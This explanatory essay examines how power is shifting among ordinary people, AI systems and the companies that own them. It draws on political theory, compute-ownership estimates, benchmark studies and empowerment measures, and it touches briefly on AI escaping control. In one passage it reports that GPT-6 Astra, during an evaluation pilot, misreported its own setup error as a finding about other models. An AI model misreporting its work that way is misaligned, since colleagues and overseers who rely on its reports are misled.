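# The balance of power between people, machines and the owners of machines

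## What the question asks, and what counts as power

The balance of power between people, advanced machines and the owners of those machines is relative, so a person can become more capable every year and still lose power if somebody else improves faster. A judgement about AI needs to draw on both the writers on technology who have worried since the 1860s that machines would come to dominate people, and the political scientists who have argued since the 1950s about what power is and how to detect it.

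### Absolute gains, relative gains and direction

Imagine a country where ten million people can each do one unit of work a day. Five firms employ another 1,000 people each. When AI arrives, each of the ten million gets an assistant that does as much work as one person, and each firm gets a million assistants.

Every citizen's capacity has doubled from one unit to two, which is an absolute gain. The five firms' capacity has risen from 5,000 units to about five million. Their share of all the work the country can do has therefore risen from 0.05 to 20 per cent, while everyone else's has fallen from 99.95 to 80 per cent. The firms have gained in relative capability, meaning what one party can do compared with another, although nobody has become less able to do anything.

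Which figure matters depends on the activity. Someone who uses the assistant to understand a diagnosis or learn Portuguese keeps the whole benefit, whatever the firms own. But someone who uses it to fight a firm in court, or to outbid the firm for land, is at a greater disadvantage than before, because the firm's advantage over a single citizen has grown from 1,000 to one to about 500,000 to one. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that a person's worth is "not absolute; but a thing dependant on the need and judgement of another". A good general is worth more in war than in peace, even if his skill stays the same. Similarly, a translator's Portuguese may be worth less once every customer has an assistant that translates.

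The shares in the example describe a level, the state of the comparison at one date. The trajectory is the direction and speed at which relative capability changes. Suppose the firms double their fleets each year while everyone else keeps one assistant. The firms' share rises from 20 per cent to 33 per cent after one year and 50 per cent after two. Ordinary people are far ahead at the start, but their lead is gone within two years. A worry about the trajectory can therefore be justified even if the owners of AI are still weak today. However, a steep rise from a tiny base may not go on long enough to matter.

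### Butler and Lewis

In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius", in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. Butler compared the engines of the steamship Great Eastern with the simple lever and argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants. He wrote that people were making machines stronger every day and giving them a capacity for self-regulation that would one day serve them as intellect serves humans. He concluded that machine supremacy was "simply a question of time". A later writer in The Press called the letter the most notable of Butler's contributions and traced ideas in his novel *Erewhon* back to it.

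The inference is weak as it stands. A party can gain power every year without ever overtaking its rival. If its share rises from 10 per cent to 20, then 25, then 27.5, with each step half the last, it will never pass 30. Butler gave neither a rate for the machines' gains nor a reason to expect them to continue. He was more careful about the difference between welfare and power. He wrote that people would live under the machines as horses and dogs live under people, kindly treated and probably better off than in their wild state. If that is possible, rising living standards are poor evidence that power has not shifted.

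Butler also wrote that the machines' dependence on people to build, feed and repair them would hold them back until they could reproduce. He ended by advising readers to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. His tone is mock-solemn, but the remark raises the question of whether a shift in power can still be undone by the time people notice it.

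Butler set machines against humanity, but C. S. Lewis denied that humanity was a single party. In *The Abolition of Man*, Lewis (1943) considered the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Anyone who can pay may use them, but paying does not give users power of their own, because the makers, the sellers, the owners of the sources of production and the officials who permit the sale can all withhold them. People are also targets of bombing from aircraft and propaganda by radio. Lewis concluded that what we call humanity's power over nature is a power "exercised by some men over other men", with nature as the instrument.

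He anticipated the reply that public ownership would cure the problem. He answered that it would change who held the power, but nations would still have power over other nations, majorities over minorities, and governments over their people. He also considered the power each generation has to shape what the next can do. He argued that a generation able to mould its descendants completely would leave them weaker, however wonderful the machines it gave them.

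Lewis's argument is strongest when the user rents the technology. If the citizen's assistant in the example runs on a firm's computers, the firm can raise the price, change what the assistant will do, or close the account. The argument is weaker when the seller cannot take the technology back. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model, and can keep using their copy as long as they have a computer able to run it. Competition also weakens the argument, because a seller who turns a customer away may only lose the sale to a rival. Lewis wrote of what power over nature "must always and essentially be", which does not allow for such differences. It is better to investigate how much of people's new capability somebody else could withdraw than to assume the answer.

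### The parties

Arguments about AI and power often involve four parties: machines, their owners, governments and ordinary people. Machines here means advanced AI systems. Owners are the people and organisations that own or control those systems and the computing they run on. Ordinary people are everyone who neither owns nor controls advanced AI systems, however much they use them. A government that trains its own models is also an owner. Someone whose pension fund holds shares in an AI company still counts as an ordinary person, because they have no control over the company or its systems.

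Ordinary people also differ from the rest in how they can act. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) distinguishes groups, which have some internal structure, such as decision-making rules, from aggregates, which have none. Meta is a group, while Facebook's users are an aggregate. Five firms can each settle on a plan next week, but ten million citizens can act together only through something like an election, a union or a boycott. The 80 per cent of capacity that citizens hold in the example therefore overstates their power, because it adds together people who will mostly not act as one.

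Whether machines are gaining power over humans is a different question from whether owners are gaining power over everyone else, and evidence on one may have no bearing on the other. If engineers solved the problem of control completely and every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, the machines would hold no power of their own. Power would stay with humans, but which humans held it would remain open. The five firms would still command a fifth of the country's capacity, and more securely, since their assistants would never refuse an instruction. If the systems instead escaped everybody's control, the owners would lose power along with everyone else, and it would matter much less who had owned what.

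Lazar offers a rough test of when a machine, rather than the people behind it, holds power over someone. The machine very likely does if it can substantially affect that person, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. Software that applies rules its designers wrote is their tool, but a system that learned its own rules, and that works too fast and too widely for its designers to control, may hold power itself. Lazar thinks chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are fairly clear cases of machines that exercise power over their users. That is open to dispute, because their developers can retrain, restrict or withdraw them, which looks like effective control over how they generally behave, if not over each conversation.

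Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and count machines as one of four actors: People, the State, Enterprises and AI. They argue that lawmakers keep regulating AI by analogy with products, platforms or infrastructure, and so miss that some systems have become centres of power. Their criterion for an actor is functional, and they make no claim about consciousness or moral status. Something counts as an actor when others must arrange their behaviour around its operations, must treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. Markets and cultures don't qualify, in their view, because neither is a bounded entity with attributable outputs. They then map five kinds of power across the four actors, and a selection from their map follows.

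| Kind of power | People | State | Enterprises | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Labour, consumer demand | Taxation, spending, regulation | Capital, pricing, employment | Steering the flow of resources, autonomous purchasing |
| Epistemic (control of data and information) | Citizen expertise, open-source knowledge | Official statistics, research funding | Data ownership, proprietary algorithms | Synthetic data, inference from models |
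| Narrative (shaping opinion) | Cultural norms, movements, the arts | Public communication, media regulation | Marketing, platform design | Selecting what people see, synthetic media, AI companions |
| Authoritative (resting on consent) | Voting, jury service | Courts, police, sovereignty | Contracts, corporate governance | Decisions that people delegate to it |
| Physical | Protest, civil resistance | Military, police | Infrastructure, logistics | Robotics, control of physical systems |

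The map is useful as a checklist because a party can lose power in one row and keep it in another. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues see AI's power today mainly in the epistemic and narrative rows. They add that AI's authority is borrowed from the people and institutions that rely on it, and cannot repair itself after a failure.

The criterion for counting as an actor is so loose that a set of traffic lights arguably meets it, since drivers arrange their behaviour around the lights, treat a red light as a command and cannot override it. The criterion lacks Lazar's condition that no other agent be in effective control. One of the scheme's own cases shows why that condition matters. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign grades to school pupils whose exams it had cancelled. No single pupil could override the algorithm, but the government kept control of it and dropped it after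 a public outcry. The scheme also groups the owners of AI with every other business, so anyone who wants to know whether owners are gaining power relative to everyone else has to split the Enterprises column in two.

### Competing definitions of power

In *The Concept of Power*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1957) gave the definition that most later writers start from or argue with: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. A policeman who turns traffic down a side street has power over the drivers, but a man on a street corner who "commands" them to keep to the right does not, because they were going to do that anyway.

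Dahl made the idea measurable with a subtraction. Let p₁ be the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not act. The amount of A's power, for that act and that response, is

M = p₁ − p₂

In Dahl's example, a student called Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a book over the holidays. His professor threatens to fail him unless he reads it, and the chance rises to 99 in 100. The professor's power over Jones's holiday reading, M, is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M would be zero if the threat had changed nothing, and negative if it had made Jones less likely to read the book.

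Dahl distinguished the amount of power from its base (the resources an actor can draw on), its means (the threats or promises that put those resources to use) and its scope (the responses the actor can affect). He acknowledged that no satisfying method combines the amount of power, its scope and the number of people subject to it into a single scale. For example, Dahl could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought no one could say whether he or the police had more power without first deciding that the two relationships were comparable. The claim that AI companies are now "more powerful than governments" has the same problem unless someone specifies over whom and in what matters.

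Readers often take Dahl to mean more than he did. In *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power*, Baldwin (2015) says that Dahl's concept of power implies nothing about what B prefers, does not require compulsion and is not zero-sum. For example, an AI company and a government that come to rely on each other may each become better able to change what the other does. Shares of capability are different because they must add up to 100 per cent, so one party can gain share only if another loses it.

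The philosopher Peter Morriss treats power as an ability, which a party can have without using it. In *Power*, Lukes (2005) describes two mistakes that follow from forgetting this. The "exercise fallacy" is to equate power with winning, and so to count who prevailed in past decisions. Dahl's own fieldwork in New Haven came close to this, because he tabulated which participants had got proposals adopted or vetoed. The "vehicle fallacy" is to equate power with the resources behind it, such as wealth or weapons. The United States had overwhelming military resources in Vietnam but could not get the outcome it wanted. Counting data centres to measure power risks the same mistake, which is a persistent problem for indices of capability.

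The political scientist Keith Dowding argues in *Power, Capability and Ableness* (2008) that reducing power to resources is not a fallacy if we measure the resources relationally, because what money can do for its holder depends on how much everybody else has. Likewise, the million assistants in the opening example give their owner more power if everyone else has one than if everyone else has a million. Dowding's argument therefore supports measuring power by comparing the parties' resources, but not by a total without that comparison.

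Morriss also distinguishes "ability", what a party can do across a range of ordinary conditions, from "ableness", what it can do in current conditions. If a company can normally switch off a service but can't during an election campaign, when regulators are watching, then during the campaign it has the ability but lacks the ableness. The definition of a formal measure of ability must specify which of the two it captures.

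Lukes thinks that all this still leaves out the most effective kind of power. He distinguishes three dimensions. The first and most visible is prevailing in an open conflict. The second, which the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz described, is control of the agenda, which keeps demands that would threaten the powerful from coming up for decision. The third and deepest is the power to shape what people perceive and want, so that they have no grievance. In 1974, Lukes defined power as A affecting B against B's interests, but he later called that a mistake. He now holds that power is a capacity, which its holder may use to advance other people's interests, and that domination is only one kind of power.

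This kind of power is hard to demonstrate when the people subject to it say they are content. Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, objected that an analyst who assigns "real" interests to others can explain away any disagreement as false consciousness, so no observation could prove the analyst wrong. Lukes replies in Hayward and Lukes (2008), *Nobody to Shoot?*, that such power has to be inferred by showing that people would have thought and acted differently without it. That makes the claim testable in principle, but the standard is demanding because researchers can rarely observe the same people without the influence.

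Lazar applies these ideas to computing. An agent can exercise power over others by affecting their interests directly, by changing their options, or by changing their beliefs and desires. AI can be used in all three ways. Lenders use models to help decide who gets a loan, platforms make some actions impossible, and search engines determine what people find. Lazar judges how much such power matters by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life they cover) and its concentration (how many people one agent can affect). He argues that AI increases all three because it lets fewer people produce larger effects on more lives. He also notes that tiny effects add up. Someone who can change each voter's likelihood of supporting a candidate by a fraction of a per cent has almost no power over any one voter, but may still decide an election in an evenly divided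 country.

### One case, several verdicts

Suppose a retailer with 200 shop workers buys software to forecast customer numbers and assign each week's shifts. Workers who turn down a shift get fewer hours the following month. A typical worker takes a Sunday shift with probability 0.3 when the firm posts it for volunteers, and with probability 0.9 when the software assigns it. The probability was 0.7 under the old system, in which a manager asked workers in person.

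Under Dahl's definition, the firm's power over Sunday working is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Under the manager it was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the software has added 0.2. The base of the firm's power is its control over hours, and the software is a means of using it. The software cannot hold the power itself, because Dahl limited the relation to human beings and their organisations. He did so to keep the subject manageable and gave no argument that machines could never qualify.

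Under Morriss's approach, an assessor looks at what the firm and its workers are able to do, not just at what the firm has decided. If the firm assigns no Sunday shifts in a quiet season, a record of its decisions would not show its power to assign them whenever it chooses. The software licence is little proof of power by itself, because workers who dislike the rota can leave for the shop next door when the town is short of labour. The firm then has less power, even though its software is the same. Workers also lose power when they can no longer do something such as plan an evening class, whether or not anyone set out to control them.

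Now suppose that the workers take Sunday shifts with probability 0.9 whether the software assigns them or the firm asks for volunteers. Dahl's M is then zero, but on Lukes's view the firm may still have power over the workers. The app may let them swap shifts but give them no way to propose two weeks' notice of the rota, so that the request never reaches anyone who could grant it. They may have come to see unpredictable hours as unavoidable. Or they may like Sundays, which pay better. Comparison with a similar shop would help to distinguish these explanations. If workers there are invited to write the rules and soon ask for notice and fewer Sundays, then the workers in the original shop were content partly because of how the firm had set things up.

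Lazar's categories also cover the software vendor, which the calculation between firm and worker leaves out. If one vendor supplies the same software to 500 retailers of this size, a change in its default settings reaches 100,000 workers. The vendor may have a great deal of power over these workers as a group while having little over any one of them.

The verdicts differ most on the software itself. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list systems that change workers' schedules, monitor their performance or adjust their pay among those that carry out consequential actions directly, sometimes with no human review. By their criterion, the software is a good candidate for an actor. Lazar's test depends on what the managers can do. If they can correct the rota, and sometimes do, the firm holds the power. If the system learned its own rules and nobody in the firm can follow or change them in time,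 some of the power may have passed to the machine.

The case is harder if every retailer has to adopt such software to compete on price, and no manager could afford to bring back predictable hours. Lukes holds that power belongs to agents who could have made a difference and whom others can hold responsible. On that view, the retailers would be constrained by a structure, and only those who could change the rules and fail to, such as legislators, would be exercising power. Clarissa Hayward, who debated the point with him in *Nobody to Shoot?*, thinks this leaves out too much. She argues that students of power should also examine constraints that no one chose, if those constraints are significant, unequal and open to remedy. Their dispute bears on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could slowly lose influence as machines replace them in work, government and culture, without anyone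 seizing power. On Hayward's view that process is a problem of power from the start, while on Lukes's it becomes one only where somebody could have stopped it.

### What to fix before measuring

To get a usable answer, an assessor has to make and state four choices in advance. The first is which parties to compare. For the shift schedule, the result differs depending on whether the assessor compares the firm with its workers, the vendor with all the workers it reaches, or the software with the people who are supposed to supervise it.

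The domain of power also matters. In a country where the firms hold 20 per cent of working capacity but hardly any of the votes, a finding about markets is weak evidence about elections unless someone can show how capacity turns into votes. Adding domains together requires weighing their outcomes, which Lukes points out always involves a value judgement. In his example, a judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than one who cannot. An overall score for "the power of AI companies" contains such weights even if its makers don't publish them.

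Which definition to use depends on the purpose. Morriss says people may want a concept of power to work out what they and others can bring about, whom to hold responsible, or how well a society serves its members. A regulator who asks which company could shut down a hospital's systems needs a measure of ability, including ability that no company has ever used. Someone negotiating with that company will care about leverage, the capacity to influence another party by withholding what it needs or by harming it. A citizen may have a valid complaint that life under AI leaves people less able to run their own affairs, even if no one is dominating anyone.

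The baseline is the easiest choice to overlook, and it can reverse the result. Each of the ten million people in the opening example can do twice as much as on the day before the assistants arrived, but their combined share of capacity is 20 percentage points lower. Each can do about a fifth less than if the 15 million assistants had been divided equally among everyone in the country.

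## Measuring who has the greater capability

Political scientists have built indices of state strength since the 1960s, and researchers now count AI chips and compare test scores for similar reasons. These methods measure resources and performance, so they cannot show what a party will get others to do. They are most useful when they compare one party's resources with everyone else's, as Dowding recommends.

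### The Composite Index of National Capability

J. David Singer created the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) in 1963 for the Correlates of War project, which collects data on wars and the states that fight them. The index is the mean of a state's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, primary energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. If x₁ is the state's amount of the first resource and X₁ is the world's amount, and so on for the other five,

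CINC = (x₁/X₁ + x₂/X₂ + x₃/X₃ + x₄/X₄ + x₅/X₅ + x₆/X₆) / 6

A state scores 0.14 if it has 12 per cent of the world's people, 9 per cent of its city dwellers, 30 per cent of its steel output, 15 per cent of its energy use, 6 per cent of its military spending and 12 per cent of its soldiers. The scores of all states add up to 1, so one state's score can rise only if others fall. If a state doubles its steel output while world output also doubles, the increase does not raise its score.

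In 2007 China scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142. Taken literally, these scores mean China had 40 per cent more capability, although the American economy was then about four times as large at market exchange rates. North Korea (0.0129) scored higher than Spain (0.0114) and Canada (0.0107), and Syria (0.0045) scored higher than Israel (0.0036).

These results follow from the choice of components. Three of the six count people, so a populous state scores well even if most of its citizens are poor and its soldiers badly equipped. Another component, steel, was a good sign of industrial strength in the early twentieth century but is a poor one now. An AI index could have similar problems if it gave half its weight to the number of people with chatbot accounts.

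### Beckley's net measure

*The Power of Nations* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Beckley, argues that gross indicators such as population and GDP are misleading, and that it is better to subtract a country's liabilities from its assets. A country of a billion people produces a great deal, but it also has to feed them, treat their illnesses and police them. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* describes the net figure as what a nation has left to use after paying its internal costs.

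A full balance sheet needs data that many states do not publish, so Beckley uses an approximation:

net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per head

The idea goes back to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who thought a nation's strength lay in some combination of the two. ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of Beckley's later book, adds that GDP per head serves as a proxy for how efficient a state's armed forces are.

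If two countries each have a GDP of 100, but one has 10 people and the other has 100, their GDPs per head are 10 and 1. Multiplying GDP by GDP per head gives the smaller country a score of 1,000 and the larger one a score of 100. Under this formula, the smaller country counts as ten times as strong, even though the two economies are the same size.

Subtracting maintenance costs directly may give a different answer. If each person costs 0.5 to maintain, the small country has 95 left over and the large one has 50, a ratio of about two to one. If each person costs 0.9, they have 91 and 10 left over, a ratio of about nine to one. The formula therefore fits best where most people in the poorer country live close to subsistence. The formula can also lower a country's score when the country gains resources. If the small country absorbs a region of 10 people who produce 10 between them, its GDP rises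 to 110, but its GDP per head falls to 5.5 and its score drops from 1,000 to 605, even if the new region covers its own maintenance costs.

The formula is badly misleading when applied to owners and ordinary people. In the earlier example of five firms and ten million citizens, the firms' 5,000 staff and five million assistants give them about 1,000 units of capacity per person, compared with two per citizen. The firms would therefore score about 125 times as high as all the citizens together. Capacity per person is a fair guide to a state's spare resources because people do most of the work there, but it is a bad guide where machines do nearly all the work.

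Direct subtraction works better. If each person uses up 0.8 units a day in food, housing and care, the citizens have 12 million units left and the firms about five million, so the firms' share rises from 20 per cent to 29. If each assistant also uses up half a unit in electricity and worn-out chips, the firms' share is 26 per cent. Unlike the multiplication, the subtraction can be applied to AI, but only by someone who knows how much both the people and the machines use up.

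### Who owns the computing

The world total of computing power is the nearest equivalent for AI to a world total of steel. The research group Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (companies that own very large fleets of data centres) held 63 per cent of it in the first quarter of 2024 and 71 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

No register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI uses sales to estimate who owns them. It first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, using company accounts, prices and analysts' reports, and then divides them among buyers. Chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves are easy to assign. Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI computing, has many customers, but it has repeatedly told investors that the largest four or five bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch splits that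 half using analysts' estimates and then compares the result with each company's capital spending.

That comparison changed the estimate for Meta. Analysts put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 11 per cent in 2024. If the share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before. This was implausible given how fast Meta's spending was growing, presumably because of AI, so Epoch raised the share to about 13 per cent. The totals therefore depend partly on the researchers' judgement. The model runs many random draws to give a range for each total.

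Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. A chip's useful speed can differ from its peak speed, depending on the task, the memory and the software.

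*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, April 2026) estimated that Google held about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the five hyperscalers. The Chinese figure excludes chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The known smuggling, tens of thousands of chips or somewhat more, would not close a gap of millions.

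Some of the other gaps matter more:

- Epoch assigns ownership informally. A data centre may belong partly to outside investors or serve as security for a loan.
- It cannot break down a large "Other" category, which includes smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, and businesses and laboratories that buy their own chips.
- Most of the data record deliveries, often to a server manufacturer, so a chip may enter the count weeks or months before anyone switches it on.

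Epoch AI's own summaries differ on the hyperscalers' share. One of its newsletters put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024. The level is therefore uncertain by several percentage points, but both summaries show it rising by a similar amount.

Epoch's ownership series stops at the end of 2025 because the figures for early 2026 were not final when it did the analysis. Nvidia's later results suggest the opposite trend. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, whose share of its data-centre revenue slipped to slightly over half.

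### Who uses it

The company that owns a chip may not be the one that decides what it computes. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips, and Epoch AI counts the chips they rent under the companies that own them. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates what five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 to do research and to train and run their models.

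| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90 per cent interval | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly its parent company, Meta |
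| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that nobody can be sure which had more. The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that buyers worldwide had received about 20 million by the end of 2025, but some of those chips were not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38 per cent of them. If it takes six months, 12 million were running, and the share is 51 per cent. Epoch concluded in May that the five probably used less than half.

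At the end of 2025 five companies owned 71 per cent of the computing, and a different but overlapping set of five probably used between a third and a half. Others use much of the computing that the hyperscalers own. Google says that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that pay to use Google's own models. Its laboratory, DeepMind, used about 1.6 million of the five million H100-equivalents that Google had bought. By analogy with Beckley's subtraction, an assessor could count only the computing a company has left after serving its cloud customers. The gross figure is still relevant to leverage, since the owner can decline to renew a customer's contract.

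The amount of computing power a company uses can also diverge from the amount it owns. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI (now SpaceXAI) had built. It has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the computing power Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, but the deal does not change the ownership figures.

Counting only the computing that leading developers use leaves out some that affects ordinary people directly. Outside analysts estimated that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's AI computing ran the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Those chips help determine what Instagram's users see, though they don't help Meta compete to build the best model.

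A developer's computing use includes use by the people it serves. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing about equally between research and serving around a billion users. At the end of the year, the half serving users came to roughly one H100-equivalent for every 1,100 of them, while the other half worked for OpenAI's research staff alone. Crediting the users' half to OpenAI overstates what the company can do for itself, but crediting it to the users overlooks OpenAI's ability to change or withdraw the service.

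### What the machines can do

Chips are an input, and two companies with equal supplies of them may get very different work out of them. The usual way to measure AI performance is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

High benchmark scores have not brought an equally large economic effect. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmarks mislead. Designers often calibrate them to separate new models from old ones, which does little to show how either compares with a person. Benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from abstract puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard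 software and 99.9 per cent with a different adapter, according to EconoTimes (2026).

Epoch tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in October. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, which involved doing graphic design, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, researching data centres and designing research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

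The graders applied the standards that Epoch uses for its employees. The leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this was still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small an allowance of text, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, which would have left a colleague who relied on the report worse off than with no report.

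*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on Epoch's work. None of the six met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A top score on the index therefore doesn't prove that a model can do Epoch's work unaided.

A pass mark makes progress look slow and then sudden. If a model's score rises from 65 to 95 per cent on each of a hundred tasks, an employer may still need a person to check and repair all of them. The employer can hand the tasks to the model once it gains the last five points. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt and Epoch had begun to automate the job. Dropping tasks that machines have mastered makes a test understate how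 much work they have taken over.

The test has other limits. It covers one small research organisation, whose own staff set the standard. It rules out human help, so it measures whether a model can replace an employee, not how much more an employee can do with the model's help. It also does not account for a model's speed or for the thousands of copies an owner can run at once.

Other tests of paid work give lower figures. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects such as architectural drawings, animations and web applications, and human judges compare each result with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, against 2.5 per cent for the best system when the index began. The judges accept or reject a whole project, whereas Epoch's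 average gives credit for each requirement met, so a score of 15.8 on one scale and 65 on the other could describe very similar work.

All these scores measure models, and a model is not always one of the parties being compared. Anyone who can pay may use Fable 5.2, so a better model makes both its owner and its customers more capable. How much each gains depends on how many copies they can run, so an assessor needs both the computing and the performance figures.

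### The choice of weights

Anyone who combines several measures has to decide how much each should count. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. For a buyer who wants programs written, the software scores are a better guide than the overall ranking.

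GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose the fields where they expect the most advanced models to earn the most. They deliberately omitted government, real estate and insurance, which therefore have no weight in the results. That is reasonable for predicting AI companies' revenue, but it makes the results less useful for judging whether officials could hand the work of government to machines. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although they judged it bad at software engineering.

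An index can also give a good measure too little weight to matter. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies Beckley's formula to forecasts for 2035 and includes the result in its index of national power. According to the institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026), the result carries 0.83 per cent of the total weight, so even a very large change in it would hardly move a country's overall score.

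A small index comparing owners with everyone else shows how much the weights given to its components can matter. The owners are the five hyperscalers, and everyone else is the rest of the world, including smaller AI companies and governments. The index has three components, each a share of a total, as in the CINC. The computing figure comes from Epoch AI, and the other two are invented.

| Component | Owners' share | Everyone else's share | Equal weights | Weights that favour computing |
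|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing | 71% | 29% | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| Money available to invest | 20% | 80% | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| Skilled human work | 2% | 98% | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| **Owners' score** | | | **31%** | **59%** |

With equal weights, the owners have 31 per cent of the capability, far less than everyone else. If computing counts for eight-tenths, the owners have 0.8 × 71 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 2 = 59 per cent, so changing only the weights between the two columns puts them ahead.

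An assessor can at least report the weight on computing at which the lead changes sides. The owners have 71 per cent of computing and an average of 11 per cent of money and work. If computing has weight w and the remainder is divided equally between money and work, the two sides are level when 71w + 11(1 − w) = 50, which gives w = 0.65. If computing deserves less than 65 per cent of the weight, everyone else is ahead.

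The direction of change is less sensitive to the weights. At the start of 2024, when the hyperscalers' share of computing was 63 per cent, the break-even weight was 0.75. If the other two components have stayed the same since, the owners have gained under every set of weights that gives computing any weight. If their share of computing had risen while their share of investment fell, the direction would also depend on the weights.

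Whether the assessor counts chips by who owns them or by who uses them matters just as much. If the assessor replaces the hyperscalers' 71 per cent with the 38 per cent of running chips that the five leading developers used, and keeps the other two figures, the owners hold less than half of every component. No choice of weights can then put them ahead.

Averaging also lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another, which would be wrong if a data centre were useless without skilled people to direct it. Multiplying the three shares and taking the cube root gives more weight to weakness in any one of them. This method gives 14.2 for the owners and 61.0 for everyone else, which reduces the owners' part of the total from 31 per cent to 19. Which method is better depends on how far machines can replace the skilled workers the owners lack. Multiplying is more accurate while models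 still fail most tasks of the kind Epoch set, but averaging will fit better as they begin to pass.

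## Measuring what people can still bring about

Shares of computing or money measure a party's resources. Another measure counts the outcomes a person could bring about, whether or not they ever do. Computer scientists developed the mathematics for simulated agents and robots, and some now apply it to people who live and work with AI.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a measure called empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel, with a person's actions going in at one end and later states of the world coming out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

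E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here, s is the person's present situation, A is an action or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state of the world afterwards. The mutual information, I(A; S′), is the number of bits someone would learn about the person's actions from seeing only the outcome. "Max" means the calculation uses the mix of actions that makes this number largest. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes that mix as a way to score the situation, not a model of what the person will do.

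*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that empowerment is log₂ N bits with perfect control over N distinguishable states, and zero with no control. Suppose a freelance illustrator can reliably end the year in any one of eight lines of work, such as book covers or medical diagrams. Her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If AI takes over four of the eight, her empowerment falls to log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she only ever wanted to draw book covers, and that work survives, her year goes as it would have anyway, but she has still lost a bit because the formula has no term for what she wants.

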